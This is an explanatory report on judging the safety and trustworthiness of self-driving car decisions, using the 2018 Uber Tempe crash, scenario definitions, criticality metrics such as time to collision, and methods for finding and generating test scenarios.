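# How to assess the safety and trustworthiness of self-driving cars' decisions in safety-critical scenarios

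## What is being assessed: a driving decision, its safety and its trustworthiness

A self-driving car is controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), which consists of the sensors, computer and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Many times a second, the ADS decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. A poor choice usually causes nothing worse than an awkward stop, but sometimes it can kill. Developers, regulators and passengers all need good reasons to rely on the system's choices in those moments. Relying on these choices is harder to justify than relying on a brake or an airbag, because the system can choose wrongly even when every part of the car works.

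That happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a multi-lane road away from any crosswalk. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

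| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
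| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

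The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. It assigned each detected object a class and, for most classes, a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded those positions, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady movement across the road. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross from their movements if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

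Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with braking increasing by no more than 5 metres per second cubed. A simple calculation from the car's speed and these limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact, far enough to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was too late, since the brakes needed 1.4 seconds just to reach the maximum permitted force. The software then held back braking for a further second, a feature Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. The car did slow slightly before impact, but mostly because its route called for a right turn ahead.

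The ADS reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. That finding does not rule out a problem with the software's decisions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document from the same investigation, reports that Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. In that simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber was testing its own fix, but the result indicates that the car's response depended on its software as well as its sensor data.

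### From sensor data to trajectory

That simulation changed the driving decision, which is the step from sensor input to trajectory. A trajectory is the planned path of the ego vehicle (the car under assessment) over the next few seconds, with its timing. In NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), it consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The decision includes timing because the same curve can be safe at 20 mph and lethal at 45 mph. It doesn't include choosing the destination or turning the finished plan into steering and brake movements. Continuing as before is also a decision, one the Uber car made repeatedly for about four seconds.

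The level of automation determines who has to make these decisions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the human supervises. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system does all the driving in its permitted conditions but needs a person ready to take over. ISO/SAE's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a feature for traffic jams on freeways. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi confined to one city centre, must also bring itself to safety if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system does the same without the limits on conditions.

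The levels describe the roles that the designers assigned, not how well the system performs, so a bad Level 4 system is still Level 4. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what J3016 offers and what its users understand and need, though they doubt that anyone could easily write a clearly better scheme.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which an ADS is designed to operate. Uber's ODD in Tempe included mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only the map limits, and the operator had to watch for the other conditions. The crash happened within this ODD. Uber's operators had also seen people cross mid-block within it and had trained for this, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal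 of crossing mid-block. Because a developer writes its own ODD, an assessor has to check what a vehicle will actually encounter on the roads inside it.

### Three ways to build the decision

Uber's software had the classical modular design. In the usual chain, as described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), sensors collect raw data, a perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their speeds, a prediction module works out where they will go, a planning module produces a trajectory, and a control layer carries it out. The modules pass each other information a person can read, such as "bicycle" or "left lane", which is why investigators could draw up such an exact timeline. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that errors in this design are easy to trace but also accumulate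 as they pass down the chain, as they did in Tempe, where a wrong label led to a wrong prediction and then to a plan to drive on.

An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping instead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a stack as end-to-end if developers optimise it as a learned policy or differentiable system whose final objective is a driving action or plan. Developers don't have to write a rule for what a bicycle will do. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave this as a reason for dropping the company's modular code, saying that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). But designers give up readable intermediate outputs, so when such a car drives at a pedestrian, there may be no label recording how the system classified that person.

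Waymo, the robotaxi operator that began as Google's self-driving project, thinks the pure form of this is a mistake. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says such systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo's alternative is also largely learned, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals run through the whole model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says a separate layer can then check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and regards the dispute as open.

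The newest design, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, takes in camera images and text and produces both words and a driving action. *Alpamayo-R1* receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short account of what it should do and why (its stated reasoning), and then generates a trajectory conditioned on that account. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on hard cases than a version that outputs only trajectories, and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. In August 2026, NVIDIA opened a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*.

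Developers disagree about how much driving should rely on language. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses one only for hints, for example that a burning vehicle ahead is a reason to turn around even though the lane is clear. NVIDIA's road tests of *Alpamayo-R1* measured 99 milliseconds from input to output, so speed seems the weaker objection. A harder objection to answer is that the text may have nothing to do with the driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of after-the-fact rationalisation, where text reads like reasoning although a separate component produced the action. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving model that does not use language, partly on the ground that most work on vision-language-action models assumes that reasoning matches action without testing it.

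### Faults and functional insufficiencies

In all three designs, a decision can go wrong because of a fault or a functional insufficiency. A fault occurs when something breaks or departs from its specification, such as when a lidar unit fails, a connector corrodes or a program crashes. A functional insufficiency occurs when everything works as built but the behaviour is still unsafe, because the design is not good enough for the situation. The car industry has separate engineering standards for the two. The Tempe crash belongs to the second kind, and the NTSB wrote of the system's "functional limitations".

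An insufficiency can be an oversight, as discarding an object's history appears to have been, or a deliberate choice, like the one-second hold on braking. Uber accepted slower reactions in return for fewer needless emergency stops, and relied on the operator to compensate. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with the rule against braking only to reduce the severity of a crash, because the combination removed a layer of protection. Uber had removed another layer by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber dropped the hold and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased in testing at up to 25 mph.

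Because faults and insufficiencies differ, an assessor has to search through situations as well as components. Engineers can look for faults part by part and guard against many of them with spares, but a spare computer running the same software would have made the same mistake about Herzberg. An insufficiency stays hidden until the car meets a triggering condition, which is something in the situation that causes hazardous behaviour in a system with no fault. In Herzberg's case, it was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where the software did not allow for anyone crossing. The distinction is somewhat less clear for learned systems, because nobody wrote down what the network should do with a person pushing a bicycle, so it is hard to say whether it "works as built".

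### Safety, trustworthiness and trust

A self-driving car is safe if the risk of harm from its driving is acceptably low. It is trustworthy to the degree that it deserves to be relied on, which requires both safe behaviour and a reason to expect that behaviour to continue on roads and in situations that are new to it. Trust is how much people actually rely on the car, which can be more or less than its safety and trustworthiness justify.

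In December 2025 Waymo reported more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. The figure is the company's own, but the margin is large. In the same week, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that a few fatal incidents involving pets had pushed Waymo to try again to win trust by publishing more about how its system works. People had reasons to be upset about the animals, but those incidents are weak evidence about how much risk passengers or pedestrians face.

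The Tempe operator made the opposite mistake. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works by itself. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The 19 uneventful minutes felt like evidence that the car could drive safely, but its system could not deal with a jaywalker.

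### The questions an assessor must answer

Assessment should establish whether a system is trustworthy, so that people can base their trust on that. This requires choosing which situations to test. In most minutes of driving, Uber's system would have been indistinguishable from a good one, and a test with pedestrians only at crosswalks would have missed its flaw.

The assessor must then decide whether the action was right, and by what standard. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer right, around an object its software had classified as stationary. That would have been sensible if the classification had been correct, but the object was a woman walking in the

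direction the car planned to steer, which made the plan terrible. An assessor who accepts the software's picture of the scene will pass decisions that an attentive human driver would never have made.

When a system explains its decisions, an assessment also needs to check whether the explanation is correct and, separately, whether the action was based on it. The Uber log at 2.5 seconds amounts to an explanation that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. This was false, but it was the real reason the car drove on. A VLA model can fail in the opposite way, by describing the scene correctly but producing a trajectory that isn't based on that description. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the direction such models give for a left or right move does not reliably predict where the trajectory goes.

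The amount of evidence also matters. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. According to the NTSB, the fleet had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had swerved away from oncoming traffic. Anyone reading that record before the crash would have learned very little about how the car would respond to a person walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue.

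## What makes a driving scenario safety-critical

An assessor who wants to know how a car will respond to a person walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue can't wait for it to happen again. Someone has to write the situation down so that engineers can run it as often as they like and change one thing at a time. Cost is another reason to use written scenarios. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argued in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that validating a highly automated car by distance driven alone is too expensive.

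ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, defines a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow one another as actions and events change them, "with goals and values within a specified situation". A scene is a snapshot of who and what is where, and how fast each is moving. ISO 34501, a vocabulary standard for test scenarios, also defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, but without the goals and values. The sequence usually includes the vehicle under test and its interactions as it drives. Neither definition includes pass/fail criteria. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a scenario a test case once someone adds them.

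### Three levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues proposed describing scenarios at three levels: functional (in words), logical (in ranges of numbers) and concrete (in single values). *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found these to be the most common categories in the literature. Here is a cut-in at each level, with invented numbers.

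| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight two-lane motorway, a car in the left lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, just ahead of it and travelling more slowly. |
| Logical | Ego speed 25 to 35 m/s. Other car's speed 15 to 30 m/s, always below the ego's. Gap as the other car enters the lane 5 to 60 m. Lane change lasts 2 to 6 s. |
| Concrete | Ego speed 30 m/s. Other car's speed 22 m/s. Gap 24 m. Lane change lasts 3 s. |

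Experts can discuss the functional version when they list hazards. Engineers use the logical version to write technical requirements, and can attach probabilities to its parameter ranges. Only the concrete version can be run as a test. Ten values for each of the four parameters would give up to 10,000 concrete cut-ins, many of them uninteresting. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a fourth, "abstract" level, which other researchers later added between functional and logical.

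*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "concrete" scenario. In the first, the scenario fixes some attributes, such as the speeds and gap in the cut-in above, but leaves open what the ego vehicle does next, so the outcome is hypothetical. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) uses the term this way. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a concrete scenario as a full trajectory of everything of interest, including the ego vehicle, so the scenario includes the crash or the escape. Two engineers who disagree about whether a cut-in is a near miss may only be using "concrete" differently.

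### Four meanings of "safety-critical"

The meaning of "safety-critical" is less settled than that of "scenario". *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) calls criticality an ambiguous term in both research and industry. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) still found no standard definition. At least four meanings are in use.

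The most obvious sign that a driving scenario is safety-critical is a collision or near-collision. Javanmardi and colleagues use a score based on this to search for dangerous scenarios. If two vehicles collide, the score is half their relative speed at impact. Otherwise, it is the negative of the smallest distance between them, so a closer pass scores higher.

Other engineers count a scenario as critical if only hard braking or a sudden swerve will prevent a crash, whether or not one happens.

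ISO 21448 suggests a different meaning, that a scenario is safety-critical if it contains a triggering condition, as Herzberg's mid-block crossing was for Uber's software. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, doesn't use the term. But its definition of operational safety covers similar hazards, including missed detections, fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and other people's foreseeable mistakes.

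People call other scenarios safety-critical mainly because they are rare. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for identifying safety-critical scenarios focus mostly on collision avoidance and on "edge cases", situations at the fringe of what a system will encounter.

A scenario can be safety-critical in one of these senses but not in another, as in the following three cases. In the first, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vans as the ego vehicle approaches at 15 m/s. The pedestrian hears it at the last moment and stays put, and the vehicle drives past. In the second, the ego vehicle mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a clear motorway, and the car behind only just stops in time. In the third, there is a piano on the pavement.

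| Meaning | Hidden pedestrian | Braking for a shadow | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision or near-collision occurs | No, unless any close pass counts | Yes | No |
| Only an extreme manoeuvre prevents a crash | No | Yes, by the car behind | No |
| A triggering condition is present | Only if the ADS mishandles hidden spaces | Yes, the shadow | Only if the ADS misreads the piano |
| The scenario is rare | No | No, bridges cast shadows every sunny day | Yes |

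The hidden pedestrian is the most troubling case because the car did something dangerous without causing harm. A search for near-collisions may miss it. The extreme-manoeuvre test also misses it, because the car only needed to slow down a little before it reached the vans. A score based only on distance would catch it, but would also flag every person waiting at a kerb while traffic passes.

That test would also have flagged the danger late in Tempe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Uber car could have stopped in time by braking steadily at about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of the software's limit. An extreme manoeuvre became necessary only because the car did not use the next two and a half seconds to brake.

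*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through an example much like the hidden pedestrian, and notes that a scenario is hazardous in the sense of ISO 21448 only if the ego vehicle behaves hazardously in it. If an assessor takes the shadow incident from one car's log and tests a different ADS on it, that system may drive under the bridge without incident. Whether something is a triggering condition therefore depends on both the scenario and the system. Harm also requires someone who could be hurt. Low sun that blinds a camera does no harm on an empty road, but it may if a cyclist is ahead.

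Rarity is the weakest of the four. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo dataset of 11 kinds of rare scenario, which made up 0.03% of the driving in 6.4 million miles of logs. The list includes flocks of birds and out-of-control motorcycles, which I doubt anyone would rank as equally critical. Rarity matters indirectly, because a learned system has had few examples of unusual objects to learn from, so they are a good place to look for triggering conditions.

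A more useful definition is that a scenario is safety-critical if harm is imminent or likely unless the ego vehicle or another road user acts well. This includes the hidden pedestrian, whose safety depended on good hearing, and the shadow from the moment the ego vehicle brakes, but excludes the piano. Triggering conditions can then be assessed separately for each system. The definition remains imprecise because nobody has set a threshold for "likely".

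The original text of the EU regulation combines rarity, weakness and urgency in its definition of critical scenarios, which are those related to edge cases and operational insufficiencies that lead to emergency operation. It contrasts them with failure scenarios, in which a component fails, and with nominal scenarios, which are "reasonably foreseeable" and non-critical. But a child running out between parked cars is both foreseeable and critical. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) still divides the required performance into nominal, critical and failure situations.

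### Reasonably foreseeable and preventable

No car can avoid every crash, so regulators need to define which ones it must avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how an assessor can check whether a collision is reasonably foreseeable and whether it is preventable.

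Engineers record how often each kind of scenario occurs in the ODD, and with what speeds and gaps, and treat scenarios above some frequency as foreseeable. To decide whether a collision is preventable, they compare the ADS with a competent human driver in the same scenario. If the human could have avoided the collision, the ADS should too.

A collision in which a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind is foreseeable, but the waiting car could hardly have prevented it. Collisions that are preventable but not foreseeable are more awkward for the clause. If a wardrobe falls from a bridge 200 metres ahead, any attentive driver would brake, but the event may be too unusual to count as foreseeable. Read literally, the clause would then not cover a car that drove into the wardrobe.

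The harder problem is deciding when the scenario starts. Suppose the pedestrian between the vans does step out, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the car takes half a second to respond, it has 2.5 metres left and would have to brake at 45 m/s², several times what tyres can deliver. At 5 m/s, it would have 7.5 metres left and need less than 1.7 m/s². The car could therefore have easily prevented the collision by slowing down when the vans came into view. If an assessor starts the scenario only when the pedestrian appears, they will judge the collision unpreventable and excuse the car for driving too fast past a blind spot.

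Both UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that only the EU regulation ties that baseline to the system's operational design domain (ODD). According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, which collisions a safe and competent driver can prevent is still a research topic.

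### Measuring criticality

A criticality metric is a number that indicates how close a scene or scenario is to a collision. Westhofen and colleagues reviewed dozens of these metrics, many of which traffic researchers developed decades ago to study human drivers. Four of them illustrate the approach. In the formulas, *d* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead.

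| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | *d* / (*v* − *u*) if *v* > *u*, otherwise infinite | Time until impact if both cars keep their speeds |
| Time headway (THW) | *d* / *v* | Time until the ego vehicle reaches the spot where the car ahead is now |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | time the second road user enters − time the first leaves | Gap between two road users' occupation of the same patch of road |
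| Required deceleration | (*v* − *u*)² / (2*d*) if *v* > *u*, otherwise 0 | Constant braking that just avoids impact if the car ahead keeps its speed |

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), 30 metres from a stopped car. Its time to collision is 30 / 15 = 2 seconds, and its headway is the same because the car ahead isn't moving. The required deceleration is 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking.

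If the car takes half a second to respond, it covers 7.5 metres in that time. That leaves 22.5 metres to stop in, which requires a deceleration of 15² / (2 × 22.5) = 5 m/s². After a full second, the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², which is beyond the limit that Uber set for its software in Tempe. The required deceleration rises faster as the delay grows, by 1.25 m/s² over the first half-second and 2.5 m/s² over the next.

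Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and another entering it. If a pedestrian leaves a crossing 3 seconds into a scenario and a car drives onto it at 3.8 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds. PET can only be calculated after the second road user arrives, so it helps people find safety-critical scenarios in driving logs but doesn't help a car decide what to do in the moment.

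TTC, headway and required deceleration each describe a single moment, so rating a whole scenario with one figure requires combining their values over time. Engineers usually take the worst value, but they can also use the total time that TTC is below some limit. Westhofen and colleagues doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

### Where the metrics go wrong

TTC works reasonably well when one car follows another, but even then it can miss danger. Suppose a car doing 31 m/s cuts in 6 metres ahead of an ego vehicle doing 30 m/s. The gap is growing, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But the headway is only 0.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle will have almost no time to respond if the other car brakes.

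Time to collision (TTC) is more ambiguous when paths cross, because published definitions can give different values for the same scene. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 metres from a pedestrian's line of travel, and the pedestrian, walking at 1.5 m/s, is 4.5 metres from the car's path. The car will reach the crossing point in 2 seconds and the pedestrian in 3. If the calculation treats both as points moving at constant speed, they never meet and TTC is infinite. The EU regulation's formula for crossing situations divides the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of travel by the car's speed, which gives a TTC of 2 seconds.

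A predictive version of PET compares the arrival times and gives a more informative result, a gap of 1 second. It still assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace, but a person on foot can stop, turn round or run within two seconds, while a car at speed can't change its path much in that time. If the pedestrian speeds up to a slow jog of 2.25 m/s, they will reach the crossing point at the same time as the car.

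The metric also depends on the source of its prediction. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the time to collision calculated from the Uber software's wrong prediction of Herzberg's path would have been infinite. A metric that relies on the car's own perception and predictions will share their errors, so it is a poor check on them.

Occlusion is the extreme version of this problem. A person hidden behind a van has no position or speed in the car's data, so they don't enter any formula. Someone with a drone recording or a simulation can include them, but the result then describes a danger the car couldn't measure directly.

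Even a correct value needs a threshold, and thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. With a stopped obstacle, the required deceleration equals the car's speed divided by twice the TTC. A TTC of 2 seconds requires 0.375 m/s² at 1.5 m/s, 3.75 m/s² at 15 m/s and 7.5 m/s² at 30 m/s, so a single 2-second limit would treat a parking manoeuvre and a motorway emergency alike. Required deceleration accounts for speed but not for ice, on which 3.75 m/s² may be more than the tyres can manage.

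Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Westhofen and colleagues describe this tradeoff in terms of sensitivity, the share of critical situations that a metric flags, and specificity, the share of harmless situations that it doesn't flag. Someone filtering a large log for later review can tolerate false alarms, but a planner that braked at every false alarm would be dangerous. Uber's one-second hold was meant to solve this problem.

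### Pedestrians, cyclists and perceived risk

Two studies from 2026 tried to do better. In one, Gamerdinger and colleagues built a metric for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle around them. The metric uses the area a pedestrian could reach within a few seconds at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, shifted slightly forward because people seldom turn round. If this area overlaps the area the car could reach, the pedestrian counts as critical. Pedestrians already on the road ahead count as critical if they are within twice the car's braking distance.

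A test of the new metric used 161,744 frames from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated traffic crashes. Time to collision (TTC) was almost always right when it flagged a pedestrian, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Time to accident, a related metric, found 97%, but about nine in ten of its alarms were false. The best existing method, a set of safe-distance rules, found 28%. The new metric found 45%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

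That is a clear improvement, although it still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians. The labelling also favours the new metric. Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled objects as critical in two ways. The first required several existing metrics to agree, including a TTC under 3 seconds. The second checked whether the object could reach the ego vehicle's path, which is close to what the new metric does. Any critical pedestrian that TTC missed at that threshold must have been labelled by the second method, so the test partly measures how well the new metric agrees with a similar rule.

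The same study trained ordinary machine-learning models to predict the labels for all kinds of road user. The best, a random forest, found 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical. The study chose the model's decision threshold on the test data, which inflates the result. It reported no separate score for cyclists.

Xiong and colleagues wanted a score that rises before a crash is seconds away. They multiply perceived risk by physical severity. Perceived risk comes from a model of where drivers feel danger. The model describes a zone ahead of the car that fades with distance, stretches at higher speeds and widens in turns. Severity grows with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and the difference in speed. They then trained a neural network to predict the score from a few moments of past movement.

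They tested the network on FLUID, a dataset of real traffic at busy urban intersections with traffic lights, in which some samples are labeled hazardous. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random hazardous sample above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Hazardous among top 100 | Hazardous among top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required deceleration | 0.493 | 72% | 59.3% |
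| PET | 0.501 | 67% | 58.4% |
| THW | 0.676 | 98% | 73.2% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk score | 0.726 | 89% | 76.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.792 | 95% | 79.9% |

Required deceleration and post-encroachment time (PET) were useless for ranking here. In one rear-end collision, the combined score began to climb about three seconds before impact, while a score based on time to collision (TTC) jumped only at the end. However, simple headway did slightly better among the top 100, so a team with time to review only a few clips would gain nothing from the neural network.

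It is also unclear how much the perceived-risk half contributes. No drivers rated these scenes, and when Xiong and colleagues tried to explain their gains, they removed a component of the network, not the model of perceived risk. More than half of the labelled samples also appear to be hazardous, since PET ranked samples essentially at random and 58% of its top 1,000 were hazardous. In ordinary driving the share would be far smaller, so a much larger part of any list of "most dangerous" scenes would be false alarms.

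## How test scenarios are found, generated and weighted

A criticality score is no use until there are scenarios to score. Engineers get them from five main sources, which they can combine.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Driving logs | Recorded positions and speeds of traffic | Real situations, and how often each one occurs |
| Crash reports | Written accounts and diagrams of crashes | Simulated versions of those crashes |
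| Expert hazard analysis | Traffic rules, crash statistics and experience | A list of scenario types to test |
| Parameter search | A logical scenario and a danger score | The parameter values with the worst scores |
| Adversarial traffic | A model of how people drive | Simulated road users that do dangerous things unusually often |

### Logs, crash reports and expert lists

Driving logs show how often ordinary events happen. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a cut-in test from 11,701 cut-ins in Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded traffic. They measured the gap and the difference in speed at the start of each one, then graded possible cut-ins by how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake compared with the human drivers in the recordings. High-risk cases need braking as hard as the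 hardest 1% of the human cases. They left out cases that need harder braking than any of the recorded drivers managed.

Driving logs contain the least data on the most dangerous scenarios, whose frequencies matter most. For example, the hardest 1% of 11,701 cut-ins is only about 117. A log also records how people responded to the car that made it. If a different ADS brakes earlier in a replay, the recorded driver behind carries on as before and may run into it. Such a crash would be an artefact of the replay.

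Crash reports describe dangerous situations that driving logs lack, but a lot can change between the report and the simulation. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crashes involving automated driving systems, recorded by the US road safety regulator NHTSA. Removing reports with redacted narratives left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235, of which 214 happened at intersections and one in a traffic circle.

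A language model then rewrote the narratives to suit the simulator, replacing some crashes with plausible alternatives, and adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together. The resulting scenarios may be good tests, but they aren't a sample of real crashes.

Models that read crash reports also invent details. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, found that such models often rely on typical roads from their training and neglect the road in the report. Their method calculates the probability of each next word twice, with and without the report, and boosts the words that the report makes more likely. If the report describes two lanes coming from the west, the method raises the probability of "two". With this method, 88.1% of the generated scenarios were critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for the baselines. But this measures only how dangerous the scenarios are,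 so a generator could score well by making every crash worse than the one in the report.

Experts can list hazards for which there is no data. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, uses expert-designed templates such as a car braking ahead of the ego vehicle. Parashar and Fan object that this template varies the two vehicles' speeds but ignores context such as road works.

Experts may also give too much attention to unusual events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test list made up mostly of events like escaped animals and falling cargo would miss most of those crashes.

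### Searching for the worst case

Once a scenario has numerical ranges, a computer can search them for the most dangerous values. In the generator that Javanmardi and colleagues built, two cars approach an intersection from opposite directions and take the same exit, each on a fixed path. The ego vehicle drives at a constant 5 m/s. The search varies each car's entry time from 0 to 10 seconds and the other car's speed from 0 to 30 m/s. It tries to maximize the score described earlier, which rises as the cars pass closer together and, if they collide, with the speed of impact.

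The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 500 candidate scenarios, recombines and alters the high-scoring ones, and repeats this for 60 generations. Ordinary genetic algorithms tend to converge on one kind of crash, so this one sorts similar candidates into "species" and carries the best of each species into the next generation.

The new part is how it measures similarity. It takes two angles at the moment when the cars are closest: θ, the difference between their headings, and φ, the direction of the other car as seen from the ego vehicle. The difference between two scenarios is then

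*d* = √(½Δθ² + ½Δφ²)

where Δθ and Δφ are the differences between their angles in radians. A candidate joins an existing species if *d* is at most 0.3. For two crashes with the same φ, that allows a difference in θ of about 24 degrees. The diversity of a whole set is the average of *d* over all pairs.

In the run that Javanmardi and colleagues present in detail, the new method found four distinct collisions at the intersection, including frontal, side and rear-end impacts. A comparison method, which judged similarity by the three input numbers, returned six scenarios that fell into only two groups by angle. At a roundabout, the new method found three distinct scenarios, while the comparison method returned nine that again fell into two groups. Average diversity over ten runs was higher with the new method in both places.

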